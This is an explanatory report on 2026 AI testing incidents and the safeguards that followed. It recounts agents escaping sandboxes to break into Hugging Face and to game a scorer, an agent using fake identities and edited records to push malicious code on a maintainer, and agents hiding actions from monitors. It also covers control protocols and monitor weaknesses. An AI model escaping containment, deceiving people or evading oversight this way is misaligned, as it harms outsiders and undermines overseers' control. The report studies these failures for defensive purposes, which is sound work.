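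The same technique could in principle detect test awareness. A classifier would need reliable examples of runs in which a model recognises that it is being tested and runs in which it does not. The hardest runs to label are those in which the model recognises the test without saying so. The classifier might learn to spot crude tests and miss recognition of subtle ones. Even a perfect classifier would only show which runs to discard, and if a model recognised nearly every test, few runs would remain for judging its conduct. OpenAI lists activation monitoring as one of the alternatives it is still investigating to reading a model's reasoning.

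### Safety cases for training

If conduct tests can't establish on their own that a model is safe, developers need to combine them with other evidence. They can do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence that a reviewer can challenge.

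A developer might justify a training run by arguing that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. The argument could rest on three claims. The first is that the model can't reach outside systems, which staff can test by trying to break the sandbox. The second is that monitors would detect an escape in time to stop it, which staff can check by staging one. The third is that the model is not inclined to escape, based on conduct tests. The model's awareness that it is being tested weakens the third claim, so the argument must rely more on the first two. Those two must also be independent, because a fault that disables both the sandbox and the monitors would invalidate the argument.

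A model's safety depends as much on where it is used as on the model itself. A safety argument that relies on a sealed training cluster no longer holds when the same model runs on a customer's laptop. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own conduct once it has wider access. The model has to pass a safety review before each new stage.

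*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI moved partway towards this on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The document argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and by November it said it had introduced them.

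OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make AI safety assessments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and attributes this to the new complexity that emerges at each level of ability. Aircraft engineers can use failure records for parts and materials that behave much the same in a new design. A new model has no comparable parts, and tests of its predecessor's conduct may be a poor guide to its own, as the regression in GPT-6.1 showed.

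Even with a numerical limit on risk, AI developers would struggle to show that a model met it. Suppose a regulator allowed one serious overstep in a million agent tasks. By the rule of three, a developer would need three million clean test runs to show with 95% confidence that a model met this limit, or 15 million if the model recognised 80% of them as tests. GPT-6 Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed tasks correspond to about 630 per million. Most of those would be far less harmful than a plane crash, but the rate is still far above one in a million.

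Aircraft and nuclear plants also need approval from a regulator outside the company, while OpenAI's reviews are internal. A safety case that limited how often a model may misreport its work, checked by an outside reviewer, would have shown whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed.

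## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: containment that failed during a test

A safety case for training relies heavily on the sandbox and the monitors. Both failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI later used the same test on GPT-6 Astra.

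### From the break-in to the reports

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and stayed active until 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to cyber tests.

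Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. A day later, the two companies worked out that they had found the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

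OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found and shut down one more version. It published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

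### What the agents wanted

According to OpenAI, the agents were cheating by looking for ExploitGym's solutions online instead of working them out. METR's more specific account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer, the program that marks the test, into accepting it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

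If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. On either account, the agents were not hostile to Hugging Face, and its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. But other tasks could give an agent a similar reason to seek something on somebody else's computer.

Hard tasks made the problem much worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Dropping the unsolved tasks would have removed much of the temptation, but a test of a model's full ability needs some tasks that earlier models could not do.

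Training had encouraged the same habits. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for a correct answer. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. In rare cases, they had also learned to leave each other notes in places not meant for communication.

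### What failed, and who had noticed

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out of the sandboxes. Their message board was also on the service, so an agent in one sandbox could use what an agent in another had discovered.

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for this capability test. After the incident, it found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Customers were probably in much less danger from these models than Hugging Face was. But a capability test has to leave out many of those safeguards, so the people running it depend on containment.

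Staff had several chances to stop the agents before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service to communicate, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

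Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and told its developer about the flaw. Cyber tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The incident response leaders had not understood how significant the message board was. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several that the company missed or failed to act on.

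The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had correctly identified the cause. They may have found it reassuring, since people who run a hacking test expect to see hacking. But an alert from such a test is harmless only if the agents are attacking their assigned targets, and these agents were attacking the environment around them.

### How long other breaches went unnoticed

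OpenAI took about eleven days to notice that agents were back on the internet, and nine days from the start of the break-in to connect them with Hugging Face. Other developers' breaches stayed hidden for longer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. It discovered the breaches by reviewing old transcripts.

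The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic discovered that batch in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth breach in it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. Anthropic said further analysis found nothing else as serious.

Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, had a similar fault in one of its own environments. On 29 July it told OpenAI that models had been able to reach the internet during a test in which the models had been told they could not. In one exercise, the made-up target shared its name with a real web domain, so a model following its instructions could end up targeting a real organisation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in one of its own tests, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

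The faults at Irregular and in Anthropic's three July cases were misconfigurations, so the models could get online without bypassing a working barrier. Testers can catch many such mistakes with little effort by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before they run a model there. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the direct connection was properly blocked and the agents found a way around the block.

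The known detection times probably understate the problem, because they exclude breaches that nobody has found. Transcript reviews also depend on accurate records. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

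### The new layers

After July, OpenAI rebuilt its research environment on the assumption that agents would sometimes defeat a barrier. The innermost layer, the sandbox, now gives agents fewer services. OpenAI removed the package service from this part of its network and is isolating or replacing other shared services, since any of them could become a way out.

Code that a model writes must now run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers, a lighter form of isolation, share the operating system of the machine they run on, so a flaw in that system can expose everything else on the machine. On 19 July, agents used such a flaw to take over a machine in OpenAI's research network. Virtual machines also have flaws, and on 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

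The next layer surrounds the cluster, a large group of connected computers that runs many jobs. High-risk jobs are not allowed to access the internet, either directly or through another system, though some can read stored copies of web pages. Separate controls at the sandbox and at the edge of the cluster each enforce these limits, and OpenAI has added measures to stop jobs from changing them.

Separate controls help most when they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers. If the barriers fail independently, its chance of passing both is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents gets through is about 11%. If a single flaw opens both barriers, each agent's chance stays at 1%, and at least one of the 1,200 will almost certainly get through. Agents that share discoveries, as these did, can succeed more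 often than either figure suggests.

Monitoring is the last layer. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity, the same limit as in the work on Astra.

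Together, those two intervals could leave an agent working for an hour after a monitor detects a problem. In July, agents posted live credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after first extracting internal data from Hugging Face. The rule therefore works best if monitors catch an agent while it is still trying to leave the sandbox. OpenAI believes its new system would have done this in July, paging the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its detection. The 27 June alert also came early, two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the run continue.

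### The pause in August

Immediately after discovering the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It moved safety research to the new environments first, which reduced the delay to that research.

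Anthropic also paused work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended some training, stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is Anthropic's account of these changes. Pausing a test prevents another escape, but it also leaves the developer knowing less about how well its next model can hack. If training continues during the pause, the developer gradually loses the information it needs to choose safeguards.

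### A second escape on 20 September

OpenAI's first fixes did not close every route to the internet. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using only an offline copy of the web. Its search tool returned unrelated results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched a copy of it for the answer. When that failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the filtering and sent at least 18 questions to a public chatbot.

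OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have been right. California later said in a complaint against the company that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, compared with eleven days in July. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended about two hours sooner.

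OpenAI had talked since August about overlapping controls, but the filtering was the only effective barrier on this route. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. An environment with many layers of control may have only one on a particular route out, so developers need to check each route separately. They also can't count an alert as containment if the agent keeps working after it.

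The incident also showed the limits of relying on the model's own conduct. OpenAI said its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the agent did it anyway. The company abandoned further training of that model.

No outside company suffered a break-in this time, but OpenAI's response was broader than the August pause. It suspended all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and looked for other gaps by having teams of agents try to break out of the system. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

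The pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI gave no estimate of its cost. It was useful because the flaws were in defences the company had already strengthened once. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found another weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

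### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that addresses the failure to stop the September run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets its own identification number, and any job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitor withdraws that permission through Control Room, and the engine rejects all further requests from the job.

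The job's own code may keep running, but it no longer has a model to direct it. OpenAI chose this point of control because researchers constantly write and change their job code, while every job has to go through a much smaller number of inference engines. An outdated or faulty script therefore can't keep an agent running after the order to stop. The order takes up to 35 seconds to work because the engines briefly store earlier permissions instead of checking with Control Room on every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

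If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed. An agent therefore could not free itself by disabling the system, but an ordinary fault could halt all of the research the system covers. At launch, this protection applied only to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also keeps checking for models started outside the system.

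CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order. In September, Control Room could have replaced the failed automatic stop, provided a monitor had the authority to use it. It would have helped much less if the decision had waited for staff who were unsure what to do. OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system and how many of those stops were false alarms. If false alarms are frequent, researchers who lose days of work to them will press for monitors that intervene less.

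### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, a week after the announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

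Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

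The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but at that figure the orders would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

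OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It cited its published reports, stronger safeguards and willingness to work with the attorney general. Anthropic's breaches support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not explain why OpenAI let the June run continue after an alert or restarted cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service.

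The nuisance claim may be harder for the state to prove. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, but the break-in mainly harmed one company. Bonta therefore relies partly on other incidents and on the damage that future ones could do.

Much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from its own technical report, so other developers may conclude it is safer to publish less. But voluntary reports had left out most of the incidents OpenAI described to investigators. In October, the company said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

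## The UK AI Security Institute's incident: making a test environment safe again

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

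The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

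In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to follow them. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

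The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. A member of the public also opened the suspect code, but in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Those people had not agreed to take part in a test.

### Why the agents were online

AISI gave the models open internet access because it wanted to know what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, who can go online and download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI says both choices were common practice among testers. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

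AISI had recent evidence that its agents looked for unintended ways to complete tasks. On 21 July, a week before discovering the incident, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating in an exercise is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but an agent that cheats may also look for shortcuts outside the exercise if it has internet access.

The exercise was difficult, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes made it harder. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. These mistakes don't fully explain why agents went beyond that scope, since some did so even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because staff had not thought that models with safety training needed one.

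AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

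### Three changes before testing resumed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three and could resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, supported the work.

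AISI began by tightening internet access. Its cyber ranges had lacked the detailed network controls it already used in all its other tests. Staff had allowed internet access by default in cyber tests, but they must now justify giving a test access.

AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action while a test is running. This works better against long attacks than short ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of forbidden actions, and each catch is independent of the others. A single harmful message would get through 5% of the time, but an agent that needs five forbidden steps would complete them unnoticed only about 3 times in 10 million (0.05⁵). The agent's real chances would be better, because a disguise that gets one action past the monitor may work again. Still, the July attack on the open-source project took many steps, so even a fairly weak monitor would have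 had several opportunities to stop it.

Finally, AISI changed how it designs tests. Staff now assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance how much it could do. They also check that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. These checks remove one reason for an agent to look for a forbidden route, and they make the results more informative, because failing an impossible task doesn't measure a model's ability.

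AISI described this work as a first phase. In August it was also auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and discussing the scope of an independent review with METR. It could not yet say when the Mythos 5 agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. On 23 October it published a further investigation into why the agent had attacked.

### Realism against safety

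The simplest way to protect outsiders is to cut the test environment off from the internet completely, but this can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that gets stuck without internet access can't look up a manual or download another tool, so it may fail an exercise that it would pass if a criminal ran it with access.

Testers could estimate the difference by running the same exercise both open and sealed, but they would need many runs. If agents succeed in 60% of open runs and 40% of sealed ones, 20 runs of each kind would give a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points on the difference. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 185 runs of each kind. If Mythos 5 overstepped as often as it did in July, it would take unsanctioned actions in nearly 40 of those 185 open runs.

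A sealed environment is also easier for an agent to recognise as a test. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. But an agent with open internet access may still not take its situation as real. AISI could not tell how far the July agents, which were on the real internet, believed they were in a fictional scenario.

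Test awareness is mainly a problem for conduct tests, so they need a situation that is believable to the model. Capability tests mainly need realistic tools. Testers can meet many of these needs without giving the model full internet access.

For capability tests, staff can provide recorded data, such as saved web pages and copies of common software. An agent can't harm anyone by reading a saved page, and every model gets the same material, which makes the results easier to compare. But the copies go out of date, and staff have to predict what an agent will need. If they leave out something important, the test understates the model's ability and gives the agent a reason to look for a way out of the test environment. OpenAI's agent looked for a way out in September when its offline search tool returned unrelated results.

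A short list of permitted addresses gives agents current tools and information, but agents can misuse the services on the list. An agent might need GitHub to download software, but the Mythos 5 agent also tried to deceive a maintainer there. Testers would have to control what the agent does on a permitted site, for example by allowing downloads and blocking posts. The services can also have security flaws. OpenAI had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication in its training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that each flaw gave them limited internet access.

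Simulated websites and people, like those in AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra, are better suited to testing how a model behaves. They need a lot of checking, since a mistake can reveal to the model that it is being tested. They are a poor way to learn whether a deception would work, because the designers decide how gullible the simulated maintainer is.

Some questions may still require the live internet. According to the AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited resources to first establish what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. It also recommends starting with lightweight tests. For internet access, this means starting with a sealed test. Testers need a more open test only if the model fails the sealed one and a success with more access would change their decision.

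### The ten American practices

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when organisations train and test agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because a recent executive order requires it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

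The practices are mainly for organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies were particularly concerned with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards. The models in OpenAI's July test fit this description. This table is based on the summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need, through a short list of addresses and a monitored gateway. Expect them to find mistakes in the set-up. Assess the risks and hold drills. |
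| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Define each agent's scope. Watch its reasoning, actions and network traffic. Keep it away from the logs. Plant decoys that reveal an escape. |
| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence<br>6. Stopping the activity | Save the model weights and secure logs. Shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. Cancel any credentials they obtained. |
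| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Rebuild from trusted copies. Fix the flaws. Check that the new controls would have caught the incident. |
| Report | 8. Telling affected parties<br>9. Telling the government<br>10. Telling the public | Warn everyone whose systems the agent used, including those who were not its final target. Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily. |

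AISI's response in July already followed much of the advice for the later stages. It stopped all related tests, cut internal access to the most capable models, and worked with GitHub to notify users and remove what the agent had left. AISI's main weaknesses were in preparation and detection. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, such as a fresh sandbox for each run. That would not have been enough at AISI, because the agents passed on accounts and instructions through GitHub, outside the sandboxes.

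If a monitor is itself a language model, an agent's output could contain text that manipulates it into missing a violation. The agencies therefore advise operators to attack their own monitors before relying on them. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

Recovery is more complicated if the incident happened during training. If a developer penalises the model for every violation a monitor reports, the model could learn to stop breaking the rules, or to break them in ways the monitor does not notice. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

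### What counts as a control incident

In what the agencies call a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks a rule or control that limits its task or protects human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, a control incident need not involve hacking. The agent could, for example, make an unauthorised payment. An event that only created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident is a near-miss.

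The rule can be implicit. AISI's incident therefore fits the definition, even though nobody had told the agents not to deceive maintainers.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a deliberate backdoor in the model or from prompt injection, in which an agent obeys a command that an attacker has hidden, for example, in a web page.

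An agent that obeyed a hidden command needs better protection from untrusted text, but one that broke the rules on its own may do so again even if everything it reads is harmless. Other copies of the same model may do the same, so the agencies recommend investigating similar agents after a control incident.

Some cases will be hard to classify. At AISI, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind with instructions. If the earlier agent counts as an attacker, the later ones were arguably following an attacker's instructions. The definition allows an incident to involve several agents, so it makes more sense to treat their actions as one incident, but investigators would still need good logs to find out which agent started it.

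Vague permission causes a similar problem. In AISI's simulated test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to proceed as approval for an attack. An operator who classed that attack as following instructions would have fewer control incidents to report.

### What voluntary guidance leaves undone

AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its view of what developers most urgently need, four days before the American practices appeared. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that those risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The American agencies likewise focus on training and testing, before the public has access to a model. AISI named the NIST centre behind the American text as one of its partners.

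The two governments' agreement is clearest in AISI's repairs, which include restricted internet access and live monitoring, both also among the American practices. AISI's new approach to test design also shares the American assumption that agents will find and use gaps. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, adds that operators should rehearse an emergency shutdown and should not rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's simulated test supports that advice, because clearly stating what was out of scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks but not all of them.

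None of this guidance is binding. AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards. The American agencies advise organisations to start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but leaders under pressure to release a model may be satisfied too easily. The agencies also recommend independent auditors, but a developer can decline to hire any.

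Existing laws require some organisations to report cybersecurity incidents, and the American practices do not change those duties. Sharing information specific to control incidents and near-misses remains voluntary. Near-misses can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but they are easy to keep quiet because no victim is likely to complain. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Other developers could have checked their own sandboxes if they had known about this.

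The practices may gain some force through the courts. Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI Consortium, predicts in the National Law Review that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. She also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company might then follow the practices to limit its liability, but a court would usually consider them only after something had gone wrong.

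Congress could require some reporting sooner. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. If the bill's definition of a security incident covered only compromised computer systems, a supplier would not have to report an agent that tried and failed to deceive a maintainer.

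## Outside testers in 2026: who saw which models, and when

The American practices recommend independent auditors, but the developer usually decides which outsiders may examine a model, how much of it they see and how long before release. These choices largely determine what testers can find, so a claim that outsiders tested a model means little unless it specifies them.

### What each level of access reveals

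Testers with the least access have only the public product. With an ordinary account, they can find out what customers can do with a model, how well its safeguards hold and whether the software around it has security flaws. In July 2025, the American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had seen an early version but attacked the released one. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then got past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

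Testers who have only the public product can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have fulfilled it, and the developer may ban their accounts for trying to find out. From May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI much more access so that it could attack the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI received "helpful-only" versions of the models, which lack some of the usual guardrails, so it could see what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. OpenAI also suspended account bans and switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately.

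Suppose two filters each independently stop 90% of attacks. Someone who faces both succeeds once in 100 attempts and has few successes to learn from. With one filter off, she succeeds once in ten attempts and knows which filter failed.

AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors, which helped AISI find the monitors' weaknesses faster. The tested model's reasoning can show whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back, and sometimes whether it recognised the test. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, a summary of METR's work, reports that full reasoning traces and background information from OpenAI made METR more confident than usual in its assessment. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed its report.

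AISI's work had led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports by August 2025. In some cases, a configuration fault had let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to evade every safeguard, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they succeeded. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the partnership well, but the number of flaws found is good evidence that the deeper access helped. That access also made the attacks easier than they would be for a criminal, so AISI's successes overstate the danger from the public product.

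Developers also save unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testers can compare checkpoints to see when a behavior appears. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Testing only the finished model could have revealed this behavior, but not that training had strengthened it. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final release candidates of its 2025 model o3, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Testers need both because a reassuring result for an early version may not hold for the one people use.

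The deepest access is to staff and internal records. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which outsiders can't learn from a public interface. METR and Redwood Research had some of this access in summer 2026, when they found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on a device that never left the building. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

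Even deep access is of limited use if testers have little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in initially had only two days on site, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

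### The dispute over who tests first

AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, but developers had routinely shown it new models early under voluntary agreements. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

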